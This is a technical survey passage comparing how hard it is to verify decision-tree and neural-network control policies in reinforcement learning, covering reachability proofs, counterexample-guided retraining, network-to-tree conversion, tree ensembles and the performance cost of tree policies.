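A decision tree can give neighbouring states opposite actions, whereas a smooth neural controller gives them similar actions and so keeps them roughly together. In the example, the tree moves carts at 0.001 and −0.001 almost 1 unit apart in one step, while the linear rule u = −0.8x would leave them 0.0004 apart. The tree splits the set of states into two pieces that together cover only 0.2 units, but a single box around both would be 1 unit long. The verifier therefore has to follow the pieces separately or accept a much looser enclosure. Schilling and colleagues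 conclude that tools for neural control loops do not carry over to trees.

Many neural controllers lack this advantage because their outputs are not continuous. The output of a cart-pole network that chooses between "left" and "right" jumps just as a tree's does, and the boundaries between its actions are usually not parallel to the axes, which makes it harder to split the state space along them.

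### Proofs in continuous time

The table shows what Schilling and colleagues proved on a laptop. Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing its free end up to a given height. Most running times in the paper's text differ from those in its table, so both appear here, with the value from the paper's table first.

| System | Tree nodes | Starting states | Proved result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
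| Quadrotor | 177 | two positions within 0.05 of zero, other variables exactly zero | stays in its corridor and reaches the goal within 30 control periods | 84 s / 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | all variables within 0.05 of zero, plus a second set with faster rotation | pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright forever | 15 s / 40 s |
| Acrobot | 7 | a box 0.001 wide in each angle, plus one point | free end reaches the required height | 101 s / 100 s |
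| Acrobot | 9 | same | same | 113 s / 112 s |
| Mountain Car (discrete time) | 9 | at rest, position −0.505 to −0.445 | reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s / 16 s |

The cart-pole tree pushes left if the pole's angle θ ≤ −0.014 or its angular velocity ω ≤ −0.201, and right otherwise. The program followed the states for half a second, after which it found no new combinations of angle and angular velocity. Neither the tree nor the pole's motion depends on the cart's position, so this result means the pole stays up indefinitely. The proof does not limit how far the cart rolls, so on a real track it could still run off the end. (The paper's text gives the cart-pole limit in degrees, but the starting set alone extends to 0.05 radians.)

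The general-purpose tool JuliaReach analysed the first four control periods of the same problem in 22 seconds, but got stuck the first time it had to cut the set. It treated every switch between actions as possible, whereas the tree algorithm follows only the branches that the current set can reach.

The quadrotor tree imitates a network that Ivanov and colleagues verified in 2019. Ivanov and colleagues had to split the starting set into 16 parts, and verifying each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no splitting. The two proofs used different tools, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the tree. Schilling and colleagues could not verify the harder cart-pole task, in which the pole starts hanging down.

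### Perfect scores without a proof

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to larger cart-pole trees in discrete time. The verifier stores the possible states as boxes, so it can cut them exactly at a tree's thresholds, and it uses interval arithmetic to enclose where each piece goes next. It deletes any box that lies inside another with the same action, which saves memory without changing the verdict. It also rounds every bound outwards so that numerical errors cannot produce a false proof of safety, though an "unsafe" verdict can still be a false alarm.

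The cart had to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 0.2094 radians (12 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. The proof had to cover every starting state with all four variables within 0.05 of zero. The researchers trained 21 trees with VIPER, the distillation method of Bastani and colleagues, and 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they chose three that scored at least 490 out of 500.

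The verifier confirmed that all six trees are safe for ten steps, but it proved none of them safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. Since an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, König and colleagues also searched for real failures. They found them for two of the trees; the other four may be safe. One of the two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

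The number of steps the verifier can prove safe also depends on how it is set up. In a single step, a box is typically at most 0.02% wider than it should be. But if that excess crosses a threshold, the tree assigns it a different action, and it becomes a separate piece that may drift far from any state the system can reach. To measure this effect, König and colleagues divided the part of the starting set that led to the first apparent violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier proved all the smaller boxes safe beyond the step at which the larger one had failed.

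### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

VESPA uses failed proofs to improve the tree. When a box leaves the safe region, the program traces it back ten steps, through the actions that led there, to states where a different action might still prevent the failure. Half of the new training runs start from these states and the rest from the usual ones. The new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. For comparison, König and colleagues also ran the procedure with all training runs starting from the usual states.

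| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean proved steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain Car: runs proved completely | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, two rounds of training with counterexamples did as well as ten rounds without them. No run produced a safety proof for all 200 steps. Memory limited 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the final trees may be safe for longer than the verifier could show. The starting average of 63.8 comes from a selected group, because the researchers excluded 13 training seeds whose trees exhausted the memory before the verifier returned a result.

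The median return after training with counterexamples was still 492, so most trees lost little and a minority lost a great deal. König and colleagues suggest that the trees got worse at long runs because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while return is measured over up to 500 steps. But the comparison runs had the same limit and their return fell by only 19 points on average, so starting from near-failures probably caused some of the loss.

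The Mountain Car results were much better. In this version the engine force is continuous, and the car, starting at rest from any position between −0.6 and −0.4, has to reach the top within 200 steps. The program divided this range into 16,384 intervals and used zonotopes instead of boxes. For the original trees, it could prove that the car reaches the top in time from an average of 55.7% of the intervals. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for the whole range. The comparison runs produced 46 such proofs, so much of the improvement came from additional training and from keeping only trees that did better in verification. All 60 runs started from just six distinct trees.

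Few of the failed Mountain Car proofs were false alarms. In a separate test with wider intervals, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a real starting point from which the car missed its goal. The Mountain Car starting set is a line, which is easy to divide finely, but dividing each of the four cart-pole variables into 16,384 parts would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

### Adding errors in the readings

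All of these proofs assume that the tree reads the true state. To allow for a reading error of up to ε in every variable, a verifier can enlarge each leaf box by ε on all sides before using the boxes to divide the set of states. The enlarged box contains every true state from which the tree might reach that leaf, and the verifier applies the leaf's action to these states. Enlarged boxes overlap, so a state near a threshold belongs to more than one piece.

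In the example with the one-test tree, suppose the position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2. The cart starts within 0.1 of the centre, so the tree might move it either way. After one step it is between 0.4 and 0.6 from the centre. An error of 0.2 cannot make it appear to be on the wrong side, so the next action brings it back to within 0.1 of the centre. The cart therefore never gets more than 0.6 from the centre, even though the tree's robustness radius at x = 0 is zero. The same proof works for any error below 0.4. With an error of 0.4, a cart at 0.4 could appear to be at 0, and the tree would move it out to 0.9.

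The overlaps would make fragmentation worse for larger trees. If angle readings could be off by up to 0.01 radians, the cart-pole tree that tests whether θ ≤ −0.014 could take either branch at any true angle between −0.024 and −0.004. The verifier would have to follow both branches each time a set of states passed through that band. VESPA's verifier runs out of memory on cart-pole even with perfect readings.

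No published closed-loop proof for a tree policy appears to account for reading errors, although doing so is well established for neural controllers. Everett adds sensor noise to the state before the controller reads it at every step of a reachability analysis. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses error limits that differ between regions of the state space and hold with high confidence. With these limits, a set of states that spans several regions also splits into branches, and the verifier has to check each branch separately, even when one lies entirely inside another.

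The available evidence on how tree policies handle noisy readings comes from simulation. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that boosted-tree policies were robust to random noise on classic control tasks. The noise was proportional to the size of each variable, so it almost vanished near zero. In cart-pole, zero is the balanced position, close to where a tree is likely to switch between pushing left and pushing right.

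## Experiments that verify both kinds of controller on the same task

A single decision by a tree is easy to check exactly, but proofs over whole trajectories are hard for both trees and networks. Few experiments measure how much easier trees are to verify on a given task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports verification times for networks only, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. Experiments that compare the two usually change the software as well as the controller, so it is often unclear which one caused a difference in speed.

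### Robustness at five Pong states

Bastani and colleagues compared a decision tree with a neural network on Atari Pong. Both controllers take a short list of numbers describing the motion of the ball and the paddle, instead of a screen image, and move the paddle up, down or not at all. The researchers measured both controllers' robustness radii at five random states.

For the 769-node tree, solving a linear program for each leaf took just under 2.9 seconds per state and gave the radius to within 0.00001. For the network, Reluplex ran four times per state with different values of ε, which gave the radius to within 0.1. These runs took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the five states. At the fifth, Reluplex had not finished after an hour. Where both methods gave an answer, verifying the tree was about 4 to 220 times as fast. To match the tree's precision by bisection, Reluplex would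 have needed about 14 more runs per state.

The tree imitates a network that plays from screen images, so the researchers trained a second network on the short list of numbers for this test. They do not report the second network's size or score, and a smaller network with the same score might have been much faster to check. They also do not report its radii, so the test does not show which controller is more robust. The times range from 12 seconds to more than an hour, so five states are too few to establish a typical time.

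Verifying the tree could also have been much faster. It took 2.9 seconds to solve up to 384 linear programs, but the gap formula gives the same radius with about 2,700 subtractions, which take an ordinary processor well under a millisecond.

Verification time also depends on the size of the tree. With DAGGER, an older distillation method, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect Pong score. Computing a radius for this tree took 36 to 40 seconds, roughly 13 times as long as for the 769-node tree. Reluplex took 12 seconds for the network at the easiest state, so a large tree can take longer to check than a network if the verifier solves a linear program for every leaf.

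Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Pong test with a current verifier. On the ACAS Xu networks, where some Reluplex runs never finished, three current tools settle each question in under two minutes. The Pong network has seven inputs and the ACAS Xu networks have five, so a current verifier would probably be much faster on Pong as well. The speedup depends on the size of the Pong network, which is unknown.

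The same paper compares two ways of proving that a cart-pole controller is stable. The optimisation program took 3.9 seconds for the tree with linear leaves. An enumerative search, the only method the researchers knew of for neural controllers, ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. This comparison is out of date because α,β-CROWN can now check Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers by branch and bound.

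### Converting a network into an equivalent tree

In the Pong test, the tree and the network computed different functions. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this difference by converting a network into a tree that takes the same action for every input. (*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* is another version of the same paper.)

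The conversion starts at the root and keeps track of the region of inputs that reach each node. At every node, it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If a ReLU can be both on and off within the region, split on the first such unit. The tests above this node have already settled all units in earlier layers, so the value entering this unit is a linear function of the measurements. The new test compares that function with zero.
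2. If every ReLU is settled but two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the region, split where their scores are equal.
3. Otherwise the action is the same throughout the region, and the node becomes a leaf.

Before each split, linear programs check that both sides contain at least one input, so the tree has no unreachable branches.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has inputs x₀ and x₁ and a single hidden unit, which computes max(0, x₁). The three actions have scores of 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). The hidden unit switches at x₁ = 0, so the root tests whether x₁ > 0. If the test fails, the first action has the highest score. Otherwise, the third action has the highest score once x₁ exceeds 0.001, so the second rule adds a test at that value. The tree has three leaves, with actions 1, 1 and 3. A single test of x₁ > 0.001 would give the same actions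 with two leaves, so the conversion, though exact, does not always produce the smallest tree.

The number of leaves depends mainly on how many linear pieces the network has. For n inputs, m actions and hidden layers of w₁, w₂, … units, Chang and colleagues prove that the size of the tree grows no faster than

(w₁ⁿ / n!) · (w₂ⁿ / n!) · … · 2ᵐ

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this bound is polynomial in the width. Doubling the width of one layer multiplies it by about 4 with two inputs and about 16 with four. Each additional hidden layer contributes another factor, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. The number of inputs has a similar effect because it appears in the exponent. A network with two hidden layers of eight units each has at most 1,369 linear pieces with two inputs, as in Mountain Car, and 26,569 with four, as in cart-pole. With the 12 inputs of a quadrotor, even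 one hidden layer of 64 units can have about four trillion.

Once the network has been converted to a tree, solving one linear program per leaf gives the tree's exact robustness radius. This is consistent with the hardness result for networks, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the network, in which case the conversion takes exponential time.

The converted tree is no easier to read than the network. On cart-pole, a test might check whether 0.8x − 0.3v + 2.1θ + 0.6ω exceeds 0.07, and the tree may contain thousands of such tests. The distilled cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues is readable because it has a single test on one variable, but it need not match the network it was distilled from in every state. Chang and colleagues intend their converted tree only for verification and keep the network in control. The converted tree and the network compute the same function,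 so a proof about the tree also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors.

### Closed-loop checks of the two equivalent forms

Chang and colleagues then used the same solver to verify the networks and their trees in the closed loop. The formula for a network needs a separate variable and on-or-off condition for every hidden unit at each time step. The tree's tests refer directly to the state, so its formula needs neither.

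The first method writes the whole run as one formula. For a Mountain Car network with one hidden unit, the solver could verify at most 38 steps within 60,000 seconds. For the equivalent tree with three leaves, it verified up to 64. On cart-pole, it could not verify more than ten steps for any network or tree.

The second method starts a new formula from a rectangle of reachable states every step or two. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the networks over 200 steps of Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast over 25 steps of cart-pole. The advantage grew with the number of layers. Converting each network took less than a minute.

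The starting sets were small. In Mountain Car, the car started at rest, with its position in a range 0.01 units wide. In cart-pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle each varied over a range of 0.1, and both velocities started at zero.

These tests use the same function and solver, so the speed-up must come from how the formula describes the controller. The conversion computes the possible on-off patterns once, whereas a solver given the original network probably has to recompute them at every time step. A specialised network verifier already removes units whose on-off state is settled, so it might gain less from the conversion. Chang and colleagues leave more extensive comparisons with such tools to future work.

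### Tree ensembles and their neural teachers

Jain and colleagues compared neural networks with tree ensembles, for which checking even a single decision is NP-hard in general. They adapted policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann describe for neural policies in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

The method groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, such as whether a truck is carrying more than two packages. For every action and every pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can take that action in some state of the first group and end up in the second. The results form a graph of all possible moves between groups. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A path to an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because one move may end in a different state of a group than the one where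 the next move begins. In that case, the method adds conditions that separate such states and builds a new graph.

Only the solver has to change with the type of policy. Marabou is used for queries about networks, and Veritas for queries about tree ensembles. Veritas searches for an input at which one action's total is higher than every other action's. It starts with a large box of inputs and narrows it until the box overlaps only one leaf in each tree.

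Comparing the action with one rival at a time would not be enough, because the action may beat each rival at some input without beating all of them at the same input. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that naively reducing multi-class verification to two-way comparisons can give incorrect results.

Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints on the inputs, but a task's rules may include conditions such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues turn these conditions into extra trees. If the variables are whole numbers, they add one tree for each combination that breaks the condition. The tree for x = 1 and y = 3 outputs a large negative number for that combination and zero elsewhere, so the action is not chosen there. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but most conditions in these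 tasks involve only a few.

The tests cover four kinds of task. Three use whole numbers: stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, and storing aircraft parts that arrive on Airbus's Beluga transport planes. In the fourth, a small robot, Turtlebot, reads distance sensors and must not drive into an obstacle several steps ahead. The ensembles have 5 to 30 trees with depths between 4 and 15, and were trained to imitate neural networks.

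On the whole-number tasks, all the ensembles except a boosted one for package delivery were faster to verify than their teachers. The difference was often several orders of magnitude. Some ensembles took seconds to prove safe, while the check of their teacher had not finished after 12 hours.

The gain in speed usually came with little loss in quality. Most ensembles chose the same action as their teacher in nearly every state, earned about the same reward and reached the goal about as often. Teachers were harder to imitate on the Beluga task, where some ensembles performed worse than their teachers. Whenever Jain and colleagues could prove a teacher safe on these tasks and also determine whether its best ensemble was safe, the ensemble was safe too.

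The selection procedure favoured small ensembles. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles with many combinations of settings and discarded any that were unsafe in test runs. From the rest they chose the one with the highest reward, breaking ties in favour of shallower and fewer trees. They tested teachers of several sizes but did not choose among them by size.

On Turtlebot, one of the two neural teachers was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe. The ensembles rotate in the last step before the wall, whereas their teacher drives forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence. The running times for this teacher and its ensembles are not directly comparable, because finding one collision is a different task from proving that none can happen.

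Some of the speed of verifying ensembles comes from Veritas. When Jain and colleagues gave the same questions about the same ensembles to the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, Veritas was at least ten times as fast, except on the smallest block-stacking tasks, where Gurobi was competitive. The gap between networks and ensembles therefore depends partly on the verifiers used, Marabou for networks and Veritas for ensembles, and a faster network verifier would narrow it.

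Veritas accounts for only part of the ensembles' advantage, because they also did better than networks in nuXmv, a general-purpose verification program designed for neither kind of policy. Jain and colleagues translated both kinds for nuXmv. It did as well as their own method or better on about half of the ensemble benchmarks, but for networks it succeeded only in finding unsafe runs in the package-delivery task.

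### Piecewise-linear decision networks

A controller can also combine features of both types. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a network that applies one linear rule in each cell of a grid. An added first layer rounds the state to its grid cell, so the remaining layers receive only the cell. These layers output the coefficients of a linear rule, which the controller applies to the exact state.

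After training, the researchers feed the network one state from each cell and record the coefficients. The verifier then needs only this table of rules, not the network. The table is equivalent to an axis-aligned tree with a linear function in each leaf, like the one Bastani and colleagues used for their stability proof. The main differences are that reinforcement learning trains the rules directly and the designer chooses the grid in advance.

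The action can jump at the border between two cells. In the paper's example with four cells, the rule for the cell where both variables are negative is

a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂

At the corner where the four cells meet, the four rules give actions between −0.17 and −0.30. Tian and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the readings, and reward fell about as fast as it did for ordinary networks. They did not test deliberately chosen errors.

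The LinCon paper compares its tool with Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools for ordinary neural controllers. All three use Flow* to follow the set of states in continuous time, but Polar and Verisig must first approximate the network. The table shows five of the 26 tests. B1 and B5 are small artificial systems, and "4 × 200" means four hidden layers of 200 units. All times are in seconds on one processor core.

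| System | State variables | Network | LinCon | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 2.3 | 125 | 413 |
| B5 | 3 | tanh, 4 × 200 | 3.3 | 157 | 1,443 |
| TORA | 4 | ReLU, 4 × 100 | 1.6 | 53 | not applicable |
| Cart-pole | 4 | tanh, 3 × 64 | 151 | failed | failed |
| Quadrotor | 12 | tanh, 3 × 64 | 1,054 | failed | failed |

LinCon completed all 26 proofs, Polar 20 and Verisig 9. Verisig does not accept ReLU networks, which were used in 12 of the tests. LinCon discards the network before the proof begins, so its time on B5 was almost the same for a network of 3 × 100 units as for one of 4 × 200, while Polar's rose from 38 to 157 seconds.

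The controllers being compared were trained separately, and some of LinCon's are very simple. On B1 and the quadrotor, the grid has only one cell, so LinCon verified a linear controller. Its speed on these two systems mostly shows that linear controllers are easy to verify and good enough for the task. On cart-pole, the grid has 16 cells, but the starting set covers only 0.001 radians of pole angle, with every other variable fixed. The cart-pole trees in the tests by König and colleagues had to meet a much harder requirement, safety from every start with all four variables within 0.05 of zero.

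The linear rules also keep the grid small. When Tian and colleagues allowed only one constant action per cell, as in an ordinary tree, they needed 254 cells on cart-pole and 412 on the quadrotor to reach the required reward. A learned tree might need fewer cells because training can adjust where it cuts.

### Separating representation, encoding, size and solver

The comparisons differ in what they keep the same.

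| Comparison | Same function? | Same solver? | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: tree over network | no | no | 4 to 220 times, or more where Reluplex timed out |
| Pong: 769-node tree over 7,967-node tree | no, but same score | yes | about 13 times |
| Chang and colleagues: converted tree over network | yes | yes | up to 21 times (Mountain Car), up to 2 times (cart-pole) |
| Jain and colleagues: ensemble over neural teacher | nearly, in most cases | no | often several orders of magnitude |
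| Jain and colleagues: Veritas over Z3 or Gurobi | yes | no | at least 10 times in most cases |
| Tian and colleagues: LinCon over Polar | no | in part | 1.4 to 55 times |

Encoding, size and solver can each change the running time by a factor of ten or more when little else changes. These factors, rather than any advantage of trees, could therefore explain the smaller speed-ups in the Pong test. The largest differences found by Jain and colleagues are harder to explain this way, especially because nuXmv also did much better on ensembles than on networks.

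König and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may arise because the boundaries between a network's actions are not parallel to the axes. The conversion by Chang and colleagues leaves these boundaries unchanged, so its speed-up must have another cause. Leaving them unchanged may also explain why the speed-up on cart-pole was only a factor of two, but no experiment has tested this by changing only the direction of the boundaries.

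For single decisions, the exact algorithm already guarantees that a tree is quick to check, so an experiment is needed only to find out how slow networks are by comparison. A fairer version of the Pong test would train a network on the short list of numbers and distil the tree from that same network. It would then compute radii at several hundred states, using the gap formula for the tree and a current verifier for the network, and report the size and score of both controllers. For closed-loop proofs, both controllers would also need the same starting set, horizon and system model.

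## What a tree policy costs in performance, size and coverage

A tree that is quick to verify is of little use if it controls the system badly. How much performance a tree loses compared with a network depends on the task, the tree's size and the training method. A tree with a single test can match a network on cart-pole, but on simulated running and walking robots, trees with about a thousand leaves have reached only about half the network's reward.

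### Distillation with VIPER

The obvious way to copy a network into a tree is to record the states the network visits, label each with the network's action, and fit a tree to these examples. But the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visits. A network that balances a pole well never lets it lean ten degrees, so the examples do not show how to recover from that angle.

DAGGER, the older distillation method, solves this problem by letting the tree act while the network labels the states the tree gets into. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, also considers how much a mistake would cost. Each round has four steps:

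1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the network) and record the states it visits.
2. Label these states with the network's actions and add them to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing states where a mistake is costly more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

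The weight of a state s in step 3 is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. Suppose a pole is almost upright, and the network would earn 150 more points after pushing left and 149 after pushing right. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might still earn 150 points and the wrong one only 5, for a weight of 145. The second state then appears 145 times as often in the training set, so CART uses its tests where they matter most.

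Bastani and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of VIPER, the reward lost over T steps is at most T times the weighted training error, plus a small term. The bound for DAGGER is also multiplied by the most reward that a single mistake can lose, which can be as large as T if one mistake ends the run. The proof requires a convex training loss, which decision trees do not have, so it does not cover the trees that VIPER produces.

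The weighting made the Pong trees much smaller. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 of the 21 points, while DAGGER needed 3,459. Scoring all 21 took a much larger tree even with VIPER, whose smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes.

### Training a tree without a network to imitate

A tree can also learn directly from reward, but gradient methods are hard to apply. They adjust each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the result. If a test's threshold moves from 0.10 to 0.11, the action stays the same at almost every state, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

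*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that keeps the hard yes-or-no tests whenever the tree acts. It computes the gradient as if each test changed smoothly from "no" to "yes" along an S-shaped curve, and it chooses the variable for each test in a similar way. A separate neural network estimates future reward during training, but the finished controller does not need it.

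Training a tree like this can be unstable, because changing the test at the root sends many states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore gradually increases the experience it collects before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount. The trees in the experiments could have up to 255 nodes, but they averaged about 50 after SYMPOL removed redundant branches.

SYMPOL's gradients are only approximate because the smooth curve differs from the function that the tree computes. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, avoid this mismatch by building a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function as an oblique tree. The network's only trainable weights are those in the tree's tests, so ordinary network training produces a tree. On tasks with up to ten discrete actions and 32 inputs, they report that these trees match ordinary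 networks. Continuous actions are harder because training has to choose a leaf for each state and also adjust the action in that leaf. For these tasks, Panda and colleagues first train several candidate leaves for each state, then gradually reduce the number to one.

### Searching for the best small tree

For very small trees, a program can try every possible tree. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) limits each test to a fixed list of thresholds, runs each candidate tree in a simulator, and keeps the one that reaches the goal fastest or balances the pole longest. The method needs neither a neural network nor the equations of motion.

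The number of candidate trees grows exponentially with the number of tests. With n tests, P possible conditions for each test and A actions, there are about Pⁿ · Aⁿ⁺¹ trees of a given shape. If each of cart-pole's four variables has ten possible thresholds, P is 40. With two actions, there are then about a million trees with three tests and about 42 trillion with seven.

The program can skip many of these trees by using earlier runs. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≥ 1, and the smallest value at which the test succeeded during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any action, so the program skips to 3. On cart-pole trees with two levels of tests, this reduced the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. In another cart-pole experiment, raising the limit from three tests to six still increased the time from 0.1 seconds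 to 40.

The result is the best tree for the chosen thresholds, size limit and starting states. If no tree in this space meets the requirement, the search proves it, which neither VIPER nor SYMPOL can do. But the guarantee covers only the starting states that the program simulated. An engineer still needs a verifier to prove that the tree is safe from every starting state in a region.

### Returns on easy and hard tasks

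In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their results with those of VIPER and SYMPOL. Higher returns are better, including on Pendulum, where the best possible return is 0.

| Task | Method | Tree size | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
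| Cart-pole | VIPER | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | VIPER | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Swimmer | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
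| LunarLander | SYMPOL | about 50 nodes (average over tasks) | −57 | 241 |
| Pendulum | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | −207 | −174 |
| Pendulum | SYMPOL | about 50 nodes (average over tasks) | −323 | −191 |

The two results for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show why the percentage of the network's return that a tree keeps can be misleading. VIPER's tree kept 96% and the smaller tree only 56%, but the smaller tree earned more reward because its teacher network earned more than twice as much as VIPER's. The two experiments may also have used different versions of the simulator. On Walker2d, the tree earned less than the network on average and was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1,061 between runs compared with the network's 401.

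Small trees may be able to land the spacecraft in LunarLander despite SYMPOL's poor score. On a version with continuous thrust, Ringer and Tokic cut a 1,024-leaf tree down to 32 leaves, and its return fell only from 237 to 206. A tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, close to SYMPOL's average. The distillation method they used can test combinations of variables, which SYMPOL cannot, and this may explain part of the difference.

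Distilling a network into a small axis-aligned tree often works worse than training the tree directly. When Marton and colleagues distilled their Pendulum network into trees with up to eight levels of tests, the average return was −854, compared with −323 for SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly. The distilled trees were also larger, averaging 292 nodes across tasks. They were produced with a simplified version of VIPER, which Marton and colleagues found to perform about as well as the original for small trees. Each average return comes from only 25 test runs.

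Trees do best when the inputs are categories. In a grid world where a robot must get past lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76. On the other grid tasks, their scores were usually almost equal. A tree can check whether the next square contains lava with a single test, but physical tasks often depend on combinations of inputs, such as angle plus velocity. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that SYMPOL may not be ideal for such tasks.

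### Why slanted boundaries need so many leaves

A rule such as "push right if 2θ + ω > 0" has a slanted boundary between its two actions. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate this boundary with a staircase. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the boundary has a slope of about 1, and the staircase may be off by about δ, then each step can be only about δ wide and the tree needs about 1/δ steps.

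With three variables, the boundary is a sloping plane. The tree has to cover this plane with patches about δ wide in two directions, which takes about (1/δ)² leaves. With d variables, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the number of leaves is on the order of

(1/δ)^(d−1)

For δ = 0.1, this gives about 1,000 leaves for four variables and a billion for ten. These figures are rough, since patches twice as wide would reduce them to 125 and about two million, but in either case the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving δ doubles the number of leaves for two variables, but multiplies it by 8 for four and by 512 for ten.

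Real trees are often far smaller than the formula suggests, for two reasons. Only the variables that jointly determine the boundary count towards d, so the rule 2θ + ω > 0 needs about 1/δ steps even if the controller also reads eight other variables. The tree can also use a different boundary from the network's if it earns the same reward. The formula gives a million leaves for Pong's seven variables at δ = 0.1, but 385 leaves were enough for a perfect score.

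An oblique tree can represent a flat slanted boundary with one test. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that oblique trees matched the networks they imitated. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* follows that work. However, computing the robustness radius of an oblique tree requires solving a linear program for each leaf, and oblique tests are harder to read.

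### Constant actions and chattering

When actions are continuous, a tree with one fixed action per leaf can also keep a system from settling at its target. The cart that moves by u = −0.8x at every step steadily approaches the centre. Suppose a tree instead divides the positions from −1 to 1 into ten equal leaves and gives each leaf the action for its middle position. The tree then moves the cart by −0.08 between 0 and 0.2, and by +0.08 between −0.2 and 0. A cart at 0.04 moves to −0.04, then back to 0.04, and so on forever.

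The tree behaves like the original rule with a sensor error of up to 0.1, half the width of a leaf. By the same calculation as for the faulty sensor, the cart eventually stays within about 0.1 of the centre, but it may never settle there. Narrower leaves keep it closer to the centre.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this effect on cart-pole and measures it by the pole's largest deviation from upright and how often the force changes direction. The distilled tree does not hold the pole exactly upright as the network does, and it keeps reversing the force. The reversals do not lower the score on ordinary cart-pole, but they could wear out a real machine's motor. Putting a linear function in each leaf, as Bastani and colleagues did for their stability proof, avoids the problem near the balanced position.

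### Whether people can read large trees

Understanding why a tree took one action is much easier than understanding the whole tree. VIPER's half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, so if it is well balanced, an auditor can trace a typical decision through about 13 tests. To know what the tree does in every situation, the auditor has to read all the leaves, which would fill almost 100 pages at one leaf per line and 50 lines per page.

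Most researchers measure readability without asking readers. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, while *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it uses, because user studies are expensive. Computing time is a poor guide to the readability of a whole tree because each decision follows only one path. Doubling the leaves in a balanced tree adds one test to each path but doubles the amount to read.

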